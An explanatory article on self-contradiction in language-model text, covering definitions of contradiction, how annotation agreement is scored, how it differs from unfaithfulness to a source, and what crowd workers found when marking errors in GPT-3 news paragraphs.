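# Self-contradiction in text generated by language models: how human annotators find it and what it shows about model errors

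## What counts as a self-contradiction and how annotation is scored

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Sometimes a model produces two statements that cannot both be true, or are very unlikely to be. Researchers call this a self-contradiction and distinguish it from contradicting a document the model was supposed to follow. Much of what they know about it comes from annotation, in which people read generated text, mark the words they think are wrong and label each mark. The counts depend heavily on what the annotators count as a contradiction and how the researchers score the marks.

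In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to mark errors in machine-written news paragraphs. Their short example of a self-contradiction begins, "Mall of America plans to lay off and furlough hundreds of its employees." In the next sentence, the mall has "no plans to restrict the number of hours workers can work." To see the problem, a reader has to remember the furloughs, recognise that the "workers" are employees of the same mall, and know that people on furlough are not allowed to work. The earlier statement, about the furloughs, is called the antecedent. The pair is a within-text contradiction because both statements appear in the same output.

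### Strict and loose definitions

Under the strict logical definition, two statements contradict each other if no possible situation makes both true. Annotation instructions sometimes use this definition. Those in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) define contradicting sentences as ones that can't be true at the same time, and give the example of one sentence saying Mary is on vacation in Florida and another saying she is working at the office.

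Even that pair needs a little knowledge of the world, since nothing in the grammar prevents Mary from being in two places. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, built this into the logic. In the simple case a text $T$ contradicts a hypothesis $H$ when $T$ entails that $H$ is false, written $T \models \neg H$. In many other cases $T$ and $H$ are consistent on their own, and the conflict appears only after one adds a body of background knowledge $K$:

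$$(K \wedge T) \models \neg H$$

(They also allow the version with $T$ and $H$ swapped, which is equivalent in classical logic.) "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna" conflict only if $K$ contains the facts that both sentences are about the same Mozart, that a person has only one birthplace, and that Salzburg and Vienna are separate places. There is no conflict if the second sentence says "Austria" instead of "Vienna", because Salzburg is in Austria, or if both sentences say "visited" instead of "was born in".

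The strict definition excludes the shopping mall example, because a mall could furlough three hundred people and leave everyone else's hours alone, which would make both sentences true. Most readers would still object to the passage, and it counts as a contradiction under a looser definition. Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning proposed that definition in 2008, and language researchers have used it widely since. *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts* restates it as saying that two passages contradict each other when it is "extremely unlikely" that anyone would take both to be true at once. The three researchers wanted a definition broad enough to cover what an analyst comparing news reports needs to know, including differing opinions as well as diverging facts.

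The drawback is that someone has to decide what "extremely unlikely" means, which is hard in one of the examples from de Marneffe and colleagues. One report on an explosion in Qana gives the toll as more than 50 civilians killed, and another gives it as 78 confirmed dead. These figures conflict only if the reader takes "more than 50" to mean fifty-something. Since 78 is more than 50, they can also be read as compatible, and the program the researchers wrote to find contradictions would accept "over 100" and "200" as compatible. Careful annotators can disagree about a case like this even when neither has missed anything.

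### The same event

Both definitions assume that the two statements concern the same thing, which can be hard to determine. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, when they collected 570,000 sentence pairs for the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences refer to the same boat. Assuming a shared event for every pair, or for none, doesn't work. Annotators who never assume one will find contradictions only between sweeping universal claims. If they always assume one, they have to say that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both.

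Bowman and colleagues got round this by tying each pair to a scene. Workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three more captions for it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to more abstract writing, such as government documents, where no photograph fixes the scene. The researchers expected this to cause trouble and were surprised that their annotators agreed well.

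Part of the explanation may be that readers consider how often such events happen. Princess Diana died once, so a report that she died in Paris and a report that the fatal crash was in London must conflict. De Marneffe and colleagues contrast this with two reports from Iraq, one of five soldiers killed in a bombing near Beiji on a Friday and the other of three killed by gunmen near Adhaim on the Saturday. Attacks on convoys were frequent enough that a sensible reader assumes the reports describe two different attacks.

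Ritter and colleagues searched statements from 117 million web pages for pairs that looked contradictory and found that most were consistent. Some pairs used different words for the same thing, such as "renal failure" and "kidney failure" for the cause of Mozart's death. Others described different people with the same name, such as John Smiths born in 1883 and 1997. Such ambiguity is less common in a paragraph that a model writes about a single shopping mall, because pronouns and repeated names usually show who or what each sentence is about. It is more common in a long story with several characters.

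### Kinds of contradiction

Some contradictions are visible in the wording itself. The plainest involve negation, as in "John bought a house near the beach" and "John didn't buy the house near the beach." Others involve numbers or dates, such as two birth years for the same John Smith, or antonyms (words with opposite meanings), such as a museum described as open on Mondays in one sentence and closed on Mondays in the next. De Marneffe and colleagues group these three kinds as the easier category in their typology.

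The typology's harder category covers conflicts that a reader has to work out. Some depend on a verb that settles whether an event took place. For example, bombers who "had not managed to enter" an embassy did not enter it. In others, two people trade roles, so that Jacques Santer succeeds Jacques Delors in one sentence and Delors succeeds Santer in the other. The category also includes conflicts that depend on subtle contrasts in word meaning or on background knowledge. In one example of the last type, the first statement says that Microsoft Israel, one of the company's first branches outside the USA, was founded in 1989, and the second says that Microsoft was established in 1989. Readers will notice something odd only if they expect a company to exist for some time before it opens foreign branches.

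Of the 131 contradictory pairs that de Marneffe and colleagues gathered from real texts, more than half fell in the easier category. Their program, which used hand-weighted rules and is now of historical interest only, did better on the easier kind. On one development set, it found five of the seven contradictions by negation but only four of the 22 that needed world knowledge. The furlough passage belongs in the harder category.

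### How a model comes to write the second statement

Nearly all current language models write from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt $c$ and the tokens already written, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The method for picking is adjustable, and in their main comparison Dou and colleagues had the software draw at random from the most likely tokens that together held 96 percent of the probability. By the time a model reaches the sentence about working hours, the sentence about furloughs is already part of its input. In the basic procedure, no separate step compares the two sentences. They stay consistent only to the extent that training has made consistent continuations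 more probable than inconsistent ones, and the model cannot go back and delete the sentence about furloughs. Many models released since late 2024 write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes, but they generate that reasoning in the same way.

### Scoring the marks

If researchers know where the real errors are, they can score an annotator, human or machine, with the measures that *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* defines for classification in general. Precision is the share of marked errors that are real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the annotator marked. Either is easy to push up at the expense of the other, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

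$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* that when researchers reward only the finding of errors, a program can get a perfect score by listing every sentence in the document, even though the list is useless. Their inconsistent documents average about 38 sentences, one of which is wrong. Listing all 38 gives a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.03 and an F1 of about 0.05.

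Often nobody knows where the real errors are, and researchers fall back on asking whether annotators agree with each other. Raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label from both, flatters annotators whenever one label dominates. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the usual corrections. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

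$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement, observed ($D_o$) and expected by chance ($D_e$), and copes with any number of annotators and with missing labels:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For both, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, read 1,000 words of generated text. Each marks 10 words as self-contradiction, and they overlap on 5 words.

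| | Ben marked | Ben left unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann marked** | 5 | 5 |
| **Ann left unmarked** | 5 | 985 |

They gave the same label to 990 words, so raw agreement is 0.99, which sounds superb. By chance they would agree on $0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9802$ of the words. Kappa is therefore $(0.99 - 0.9802)/(1 - 0.9802)$, or 0.495. Alpha also comes to 0.495. (The two need not match exactly: kappa takes chance from each annotator's own habits, alpha from everybody's labels pooled.)

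We can also compute Ann's F1 by treating Ben's marks as correct, which gives 0.5. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* notes that F1 ignores items both annotators left unmarked, so ten thousand more unmarked words would not change it. But F1 can change a great deal depending on where the annotators' marks start and end. If only exact matches count, and Ann marks "no plans to restrict" where Ben marks "restrict the number of hours", they score zero on a contradiction both saw.

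Averaging kappa across paragraphs can undo the correction for chance, even when the marks stay the same. Suppose the 1,000 words come as ten paragraphs of 100 words, all the marks fall in one paragraph, and the researchers compute kappa for each paragraph and average the results. The paragraph with the marks scores 0.44. In the other nine, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. If the researchers count an unmarked paragraph as perfect agreement, they enter a 1 for each of the nine, and the average is 0.94.

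Something like this probably happened in the news study. To save computation, Dou and colleagues calculated alpha for each paragraph and averaged the results, which gave 0.87 for self-contradiction. Yet of the words that at least one of the ten annotators per paragraph marked as self-contradiction, a second annotator also marked only 26 percent. Dou and colleagues warn that alpha may be deceptively high for rare errors because so many words are unmarked. The averaging may be the larger cause, since Ann and Ben's pooled score stayed at 0.495 even though 98.5 percent of the text had no mark from either of them.

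No measure of agreement can detect errors that every annotator missed. Suppose the 1,000 words contain 40 words of self-contradiction, including all 15 that Ann or Ben marked. Each annotator then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The 25 words they both missed fall in the bottom right cell of the table, so kappa counts them as agreement.

Many of the high agreement figures in the literature come from people judging pairs of texts they were given. Bowman and colleagues report 0.77 for contradictions on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. De Marneffe and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their own labels and those of a US government institute for the same pairs. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, kept a contradictory conversation for their test set only if three further people confirmed the contradiction,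 so agreement on those items is complete by design. These results are good evidence that people recognise a contradiction once they are looking at both halves of it.

Finding a self-contradiction unprompted is harder. When Dou and colleagues scored single annotators against the combined marks of the other nine, precision for self-contradiction was 0.51 and recall was 0.09. Actual recall may be even lower, because a contradiction that all ten annotators missed was not counted.

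## Why contradicting oneself differs from contradicting a source

A statement that contradicts the source (the document, data or prompt that the text should follow), or has no support in it, is a faithfulness error. A statement that is false of the world is a factual error, whatever the source contains. A statement that conflicts with something else in the same text is a self-contradiction. Annotators can object to any of these errors, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

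### One source, five summaries

Suppose a model has to summarise this source: "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a world's fair." The year is wrong, since the tower opened in 1889. Here are five summaries the model might write.

| Summary | Follows from the source? | True? | Consistent with itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's company built the tower for a world's fair. | yes | yes | yes |
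| The tower opened in 1899. | yes | no | yes |
| The tower opened in 1889. | no | yes | yes |
| The tower opened in 1925. | no | no | yes |
| The tower opened in 1899. Crowds came in 1889, its opening year. | no | no | no |

Only the last summary contradicts itself, and there the sentence that departs from the source is the true one.

Three yes-or-no standards allow eight combinations, and the table lists five. Two of the missing three are impossible because sentences that are all true cannot contradict each other, whether or not they follow from a source. In the third, the text follows from its source but contradicts itself, which can happen only in the unusual case where the source contradicts itself.

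Real summaries can also be true without being faithful to their source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected five one-sentence summaries for each of 500 BBC articles, four from computer systems and one from the BBC's own journalists. Three trained annotators marked words that the article did not support. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and web search to check whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true. For the best system, 26.9 percent of summaries were faithful, and another 7.8 percent were unfaithful but true. Those systems are long obsolete, but the journalists' summaries were no more faithful. 76.9 percent of them contained something the article did not support, mostly because a BBC opening sentence often carries information that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues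 consider such additions acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, an allowance nobody makes for a summary that contradicts itself.

### From faithfulness to consistency

Call the source $D$ and the sentences of the summary $s_1, \ldots, s_n$. Suppose that every sentence follows from the source:

$$D \models s_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

This means that $s_i$ is true in every possible situation where $D$ is true. If the source is consistent, there is at least one situation where all of it is true. Every sentence of the summary is also true in that situation, so the sentences can all be true together and do not contradict each other.

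If two statements $s_i$ and $s_j$ in a summary cannot both be true, and the source is consistent, at least one of them does not follow from the source. Every self-contradiction in a summary of a consistent source therefore involves a faithfulness error.

Sometimes the logic also shows where the error is. If $s_i$ follows from the source and $s_j$ is incompatible with $s_i$, then $D \models \neg s_j$, so $s_j$ contradicts the source, as the claim about the crowds of 1889 does in the last summary. In other cases, neither sentence follows from the source. The Eiffel source contains nothing about building materials, so a summary could make the tower entirely of iron in one sentence and entirely of timber in the next without contradicting the source. An annotator would flag both sentences when checking whether each follows from the source, but neither when checking only for conflicts with it.

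*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes self-contradictions as content that is consistent with the input but conflicts with what the model has already written. This is possible if "consistent" means not contradicting the input, but not if it means following from an input that is itself consistent.

The argument does not work in the other direction. A summary that consists of one wrong date has a faithfulness error and nothing for the date to conflict with. Between 73 and 79 percent of the summaries from the four systems that Maynez and colleagues evaluated contained unsupported words, and a single sentence leaves little room for self-contradiction. (Another system came close, with "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate". Strictly speaking, an MP could change parties.)

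One idealisation in the argument is its strict definition of contradiction. Suppose a source reports that Rovers won the second match of a cup tie 2–1 but United went through on total goals. A model summarises this as "Rovers beat United 2–1. United went through to the next round." Both sentences follow from the source, but the summary is at fault for leaving out the other match. A reader who has not seen the source may think it extremely unlikely that both sentences are true, which is enough to mark a contradiction on the loose definition.

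Treating annotators' idea of faithfulness as entailment is the other idealisation, since the two match only roughly. Maynez and colleagues trained a program to judge whether a summary follows from its article, and its scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.43. The usual measures of similarity to a reference summary correlated at 0.20 at most. Some of the gap between 0.43 and 1 must be due to the program, which was trained on pairs of single sentences but used on whole articles.

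### When the source contradicts itself

If a long article dates the opening of the tower to 1889 in one paragraph and 1899 in another, a summary that repeats both dates contradicts itself, even though a passage in the article supports each date. Annotators can't use strict entailment to check the summary against the article, because the article is inconsistent and in classical logic every sentence follows from it, including the sentence that the tower is made of timber. They have to ask instead whether some passage supports each claim. A careful writer can avoid the contradiction by reporting that the article gives two dates, which is faithful, true and consistent.

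*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) requires every definition of a model error to include a "conflict policy", a rule for what counts as true when parts of the reference material contradict each other.

The exception becomes much larger if the source is everything a model learned from. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for unsupported model output, compares text that has no source document with the model's training data. It does not count a statement as an error of this kind if any part of the training data supports it. Most web pages about the invention of the telephone credit Alexander Graham Bell, but some credit Antonio Meucci. A model that credited Bell alone in its first paragraph and Meucci alone in its third would contradict itself, but neither statement would count as an error under this standard because the training data would support both.

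### What changes for the annotator

To find a faithfulness error, an annotator has to read the source as well as the output. The source may be far longer, as is common in data-to-text generation, where a model turns tables or data feeds into prose. The weather data in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) averaged about 3,300 tokens per forecast. The texts that annotators marked in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 118 words.

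To find a self-contradiction, an annotator needs only the output and some general knowledge, but has to remember more of the output than when checking it against a source. Checking $n$ sentences against a source takes $n$ comparisons, while checking them against each other takes $n(n-1)/2$. That is 5 versus 10 comparisons for five sentences, and 100 versus 4,950 for a hundred. Readers don't compare every pair, so the longer the text, the more they depend on remembering the relevant earlier sentence when they reach one that contradicts it.

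Annotators can also disagree when they have the source. In a project by Kasner and colleagues, seven in-house annotators marked the same 12 texts, and their average F1 against each other was 0.44, even with partial credit for overlapping marks. Three people who judged whole outputs for Song and colleagues agreed well on statements that contradict the data, with an alpha of 0.81, but much less on statements that the data could not confirm.

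When a user asks a model to describe a person or explain a topic, there is often no source to check the text against. Annotators can still check whether the text contradicts itself. They can also look for evidence elsewhere, but Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, could not resolve about a third of ChatGPT's contradictions using online text.

A contradiction with a source also shows which sentence is at fault, because the source is assumed to be correct for the purposes of the task. A self-contradiction proves only that at least one of the two statements is false. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers a question about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, by describing Adam Silver. A few sentences later it calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor. Any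 reader can see that the name has changed, but only one who knows basketball can tell which name is wrong.

When a model contradicts itself, the conflict appears in the later sentence, but either sentence or both may be false. Mündler and colleagues checked contradictory pairs from the ChatGPT of 2023 and found that both sentences were false in 63.1 percent of them. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) defines this kind of error too narrowly, as output that is factually correct but conflicts with what the model generated earlier.

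The two kinds of contradiction therefore need different repairs. When a text contradicts its source, an editor replaces the wrong detail with the one in the source or cuts whatever the source doesn't support. The editor also has to correct every statement that depends on the wrong detail. If the source gives a different opening year, both sentences in "The tower opened in 1925. It turned ten in 1935" are unfaithful to it, though they are consistent with each other. Correcting only the first date would make the text contradict itself.

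Without a source to check against, an editor can remove a contradiction without determining which statement is true. In one example from Mündler and colleagues, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of the PlayStation series in one sentence and the fourth in another. Their program kept the release date and deleted the generation. This removed the contradiction, but it also removed the correct fact that the PlayStation 4 is the fourth in its series.

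### How error schemes classify the case

Researchers call most of these failures "hallucination", a word with no agreed definition. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), early researchers in language generation used it for text that is unfaithful to a source. Later researchers extended it to falsehoods, and then to conflicts with instructions, context or logic. The table lists the names for each failure under different schemes, including the one in another widely used survey, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

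| Scheme | Conflict with the source | Conflict with the world | Conflict within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination | separate judgment of truth | no label |
| Zhang and colleagues | input-conflicting | fact-conflicting | context-conflicting |
| Huang and colleagues | context inconsistency | factuality hallucination | logical inconsistency |
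| Bang and colleagues | intrinsic hallucination | factuality, not a hallucination | no label |
| Kasner and colleagues | Contradictory, Not checkable | no label | no label |
| Song and colleagues | Incorrect Fact, Not Checkable | no label | no label |

Maynez and colleagues call an error in a summary an intrinsic hallucination when it misuses material from the document. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when summarizing an article in which Khan was a likely candidate for the job. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the document, such as the first name Nigel for a politician called Zac Goldsmith. Both types are defined by comparing the summary with the document, and researchers who study single sentences have little use for a third type for summaries that contradict themselves.

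Zhang and colleagues' survey, first circulated in 2023, covers chatbots that produce long answers, often with no document to follow. Its three types of hallucination closely match the three standards. Bang and colleagues returned to two types. They object that Zhang and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, confuse hallucination with plain falsehood and overlook the training data. Bang and colleagues' opening sentence includes inconsistency with a model's "own previous outputs" among the things people call hallucination, but they don't mention it in either of their own two types.

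Huang and colleagues have a label for self-contradiction, but they place it under faithfulness, beside departures from the user's instructions and from the user's material. So does *HAD* (2025), a scheme of 11 narrow categories, one of which is "Contradiction within Output Content". The example from Huang and colleagues shows how close the categories can be. Asked to solve $2x + 3 = 11$, a model correctly reaches $2x = 8$ and then concludes that $x = 3$. The conclusion conflicts with the step before it. Since that step follows from the equation in the prompt, the conclusion also contradicts the prompt, just as the entailment argument predicts. (The survey has a small self-contradiction of its own here. Its table gives the model's wrong answer as 3 and its text gives it as 4, which is the right answer. A reader can settle the matter by going back to the equation.)

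The word "context" can mislead anyone comparing these schemes, because Zhang and colleagues use it for the model's own earlier text, while Huang and colleagues use it for material from the user. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) keeps the name "context-conflicting" but defines it as contradicting information that the user provided, which leaves no category for self-contradiction. Confusing the two senses can also distort estimates of how common self-contradiction is. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from one model, 27.4 percent of the marked errors are "Context Inconsistency" and 1.1 percent are "Logical Inconsistency". Judging by their names, the labels appear to follow Huang and colleagues. If so, a reader who took "context" in Zhang and colleagues' sense would overestimate self-contradiction by a factor of about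 25.

The label "Contradiction" is also ambiguous. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination data sets, groups labels such as "Conflict", "Contradiction" and "Contradictory Hallucination" as conflict-like errors, and most of these concern conflict with a reference rather than self-contradiction.

The data-to-text schemes are the clearest examples of schemes with no separate label for self-contradiction. Kasner and colleagues define "Contradictory" as contradicting the data. Their other five labels are "Not checkable", "Misleading", "Incoherent", "Repetitive" and "Other". "Repetitive" covers facts the text has already mentioned, so annotators have to compare parts of the text with each other, but only to find repetition. Song and colleagues use four labels and put repetition under "Other". In both schemes, an annotator who noticed that two sentences contradicted each other would have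 to mark one as an error against the data or put the contradiction in a catch-all category.

Marking self-contradictions only as errors against the data has little effect on the error count. As long as the data are consistent, any self-contradiction contains a statement that the data contradict or do not support, and careful annotators will mark that statement anyway. But the marks can't be used to count how often the models contradicted themselves. A forecast that predicts a dry Monday and later mentions Monday's rain gets one mark for contradicting the data, the same as a forecast that mentions Monday only once and gets it wrong.

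### Is it one failure or two?

One argument against separating the two errors is that a model's earlier sentences are part of its input, like the prompt. If a user pastes in a paragraph and asks for a continuation, and the model adds a sentence that conflicts with the paragraph, annotators would say that it contradicted its source. If the model had written the paragraph itself, they would call the same sentence a self-contradiction. Yet the input could be the same string of tokens in both cases, apart from the markers that chat software adds to separate speakers, and identical strings give identical probabilities for the next token. Dou and colleagues sort contradictions in news text by who wrote the earlier statement, and others do the same for the two sides of a chatbot conversation. On this view, such labels record only where the earlier statement came from and give no information about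 the model's error.

The suspected causes also overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models contradict themselves when they lose track of a long context, and they report that models also contradict the user's material in long inputs. They gave the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. It named one that the paragraphs never mention. Huang and colleagues point out that models tend to give most weight to nearby words, which would make them likely to neglect a distant sentence, whether the model or the user wrote it.

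*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* supports the same view more generally. It defines each type of hallucination by what the text is compared with, what the model could see and how conflicts are resolved. Self-contradiction would then be the type in which the text is compared with the model's own earlier text.

Annotators need to distinguish self-contradiction from contradiction of a source because the comparison they make determines what they have to read and what they can conclude. The task gives the source authority, at least until someone finds a mistake in it, but a model's earlier sentence has no such standing and may itself be the error. Suppose the source says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, but the model's summary begins "The tower opened in 1889" and must next give the year the tower turned twenty. The model must write 1919 to follow the source but 1909 to agree with its own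 first sentence. It cannot do both unless it openly retracts the first sentence, so an instruction to "respect the context" would be ambiguous.

Huang and colleagues describe a fault they call over-confidence, in which a model attends so heavily to the text it has already written that it strays from the source. Attending even more to its own text would presumably make the model contradict itself less often but make this fault worse. If self-contradictions and contradictions of the source can move in opposite directions, a single rate for both could stay flat while each of them changed.

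Resampled contradictions are even harder to explain as neglect of context. Mündler and colleagues had a model write a sentence and then a second version of it from the same preceding text. Neither version was part of the input when the model wrote the other, so when the two conflict, the model has not overlooked anything it wrote. A defender of the single-failure view can answer that these conflicts come from random choices among facts the model is unsure of, and limit the claim to contradictions within a text. The view may well be right about the cause of those contradictions. An experiment could test this by presenting the same paragraph to a model once as the user's and once as its own, and counting how often the next sentence conflicts with it.

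## Crowd workers marking errors in machine-written news paragraphs

By 2021, people hired online could no longer reliably tell whether a news story came from a journalist or from GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. Dou and colleagues thought these readers could still find faults in machine-written text if asked to mark the words and explain the problem, so they built an annotation scheme called Scarecrow, which gave self-contradiction its own label. The models they tested are long obsolete and the error rates are of historical interest, but the data are still useful evidence of how ordinary readers apply the label and how far to trust their marks.

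### Texts, labels and training

Each text opens with a prompt, the first sentence of a real news article from January 2020. GPT-3 could not have memorised these articles because its training data stopped in 2019. The pandemic had also not yet taken over the news. A model continued the prompt for 80 to 145 tokens, about a paragraph. For comparison, some texts kept the journalist's own continuation. The workers knew that a person had written the prompt but not who or what had written the rest.

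The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. GPT-2 XL and Grover share a design and have 1.5 billion parameters each, but Grover was trained on news articles. Of the 1,308 paragraphs, 987 came from GPT-3 under fourteen settings, 79 from journalists and about 80 from each of the other models.

In several pilot rounds, 30 workers marked errors in 60 paragraphs without a fixed list of labels. Dou and colleagues combined what these workers noticed with their own linguistic analysis to choose ten labels.

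| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Grammar and Usage | missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words |
| Off-Prompt | text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it |
| Redundant | repeated words or ideas |
| Self-Contradiction | conflict with something earlier in the generated text |
| Incoherent | confusing text that fits none of the labels above |
| Bad Math | wrong sums or conversions |
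| Encyclopedic | statements the reader knows to be false |
| Commonsense | violations of everyday knowledge |
| Needs Google | claims the reader would have to look up |
| Technical Jargon | terms that take expertise to understand |

The last two labels flag difficulties for the reader, which need not be errors.

Workers earned $40 for taking a training course with a test, and needed 90 out of 100 points to continue. The course explained each label and followed it with an exercise, for a total of ten exercises worth 5 points each. Ten multiple-choice questions were worth 3 points each. The remaining 20 points were for finding errors in a complete paragraph that contained seven, and workers got full marks if they found five. A worker who failed the only exercise on self-contradiction could still pass.

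Ten workers then read each paragraph and earned $3.50 per reading. Half the readings took less than about three and a half minutes. The 13,056 readings produced 41,862 marks, about three per reading.

### From highlighted words to an explanation

In one of the training examples, McDonald's is considering a design to replace its "cardboard packaging". A Mr Gore-Cotter then acknowledges the concern about waste and mentions "a new design that minimises the plastic bag".

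A worker who objects to this passage first highlights the smallest stretch of text that contains the problem, "plastic bag". The worker labels it Self-Contradiction and also highlights the antecedent, "cardboard packaging". The worker then rates the severity from 1 to 3. Level 1 is a small problem with almost no effect on quality, level 2 is a clear fault in text that is still understandable, and level 3 almost completely ruins the text. Finally, the worker explains the objection in free text. The sample explanation for this passage is that minimising the plastic bag contradicts the stated goal of replacing cardboard.

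Marking the antecedent lets other researchers check the worker's judgment later. Without it, they would see an objection to a plastic bag and have to guess which earlier words it conflicts with. Redundant is the other label that requires an antecedent, but workers' explanations for it were short, along the lines of "This was already stated." Workers wrote longer explanations for self-contradictions because they had to describe what the text had reversed.

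A conflict counts as Self-Contradiction only if both conflicting statements are in the generated text. If the prompt reports record economic growth in China and the continuation says the Chinese economy fell 10 percent in a month, the error is Off-Prompt. Off-Prompt also covers text that goes off topic without contradicting the prompt, such as a remark about dentists in a story about dogs. Readers therefore can't tell from the published Off-Prompt counts how often models contradicted their prompts, or whether they did so more often than they contradicted themselves.

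The rule also applies differently to journalists than to models. A journalist whose second sentence contradicts the first has contradicted themselves, but the correct label is Off-Prompt because the first sentence is the prompt.

### How readers understood the label

The quotation in the packaging passage ought to be about the design in the sentence before it, but it seems to be about a different one. Readers might reasonably call this incoherent, but it is not strictly a contradiction, since a restaurant chain can both replace its cardboard and cut down on plastic bags. It hardly meets the looser standard either, because a company worried about waste might well do both.

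In their summary of the labels, Dou and colleagues use a variant of the shopping mall example, in which the railway company Amtrak plans to lay off many employees "though" it has no plans to cut employee hours. This version doesn't mention furloughs, and "though" marks the contrast. The sentence makes sense as business news, since companies often lay off some staff while keeping everyone else on full hours.

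The researchers wrote these examples themselves and used many like them in training, so to some extent they taught workers a broad notion of contradiction. The workers' own explanations are better evidence of how lay readers think. One worker objected that villagers rescue a woman named Rinku from her house, although in an earlier passage they find her near a tea stall. This is strictly a contradiction if there was only one rescue. Another wrote that a man who wasn't interested in a woman would not have been attracted to her "for years", which is a judgment about people that isn't always true. A third asked how a team could "end up with a title" after losing the final. The team might hold some other title, but most sports fans would share the objection.

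All three workers judged whether the text still made sense given what they had already read. That is a reasonable test for a reader, but it means the Self-Contradiction count includes some logically consistent passages.

The count also leaves out some logical contradictions that were given other labels. In one training example, an account with over 500,000 followers loses about half of them, "some 4,000". Half of 500,000 is 250,000, so the sentence cannot be true, but the example is labeled Bad Math. Another passage, set in 2021, says that year's heat had effects in 2017, and it is labeled Commonsense. Workers could put several overlapping marks on the same words, but each mark carried only one label, and workers were trained to use other labels for conflicts over numbers and dates. These contradictions are among the easiest to verify, so leaving them out probably makes the remaining ones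 look more subjective than self-contradictions are in general.

### Why the weakest model contradicted itself least

To compare models, Dou and colleagues calculated the share of each paragraph's tokens that workers had marked with each label. With all models on the same settings, larger models made fewer encyclopedic and commonsense errors and were less often incoherent. But GPT-2 Small, the smallest and weakest model, had the lowest rate of self-contradiction. The larger models had higher rates, and journalists had a lower rate than those larger models.

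The researchers' explanation is that GPT-2 Small rarely made a point clear enough to contradict. They reproduce one of its paragraphs in which annotators marked every word as Off-Prompt or Incoherent. A GPT-3 paragraph beside it is mostly readable and consists largely of claims a reader would need to look up, but it includes two severe self-contradictions.

This is partly because a paragraph with more claims has more pairs of claims that can conflict. Suppose a weak model's paragraph contains three clear claims about its subject and a strong model's contains eight. The three claims form 3 pairs, and the eight form 28. If one pair in 30 conflicts in the weak model's text and one in 100 in the strong model's, the weak model would average 0.10 contradictions per paragraph and the strong model 0.28. The strong model would have nearly three times as many contradictions per paragraph, even though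 any two of its claims are less likely to conflict.

Another possibility is that GPT-2 Small did contradict itself and the workers didn't mark it. A worker who has just marked a whole paragraph as incoherent has little reason to look for contradictions in it. Dou and colleagues raise a similar concern when they ask how many layers of overlapping marks workers will add. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the published counts, and either one would make a bad model look better than it is.

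Repetition can make a story absurdly monotonous even when no two sentences conflict. One example is the story about a missing boy on the project's web page, *Scarecrow* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), where visitors can try the marking tool. In seven sentences, police suspend the search each night and resume it at seven each morning, from Thursday to Sunday.

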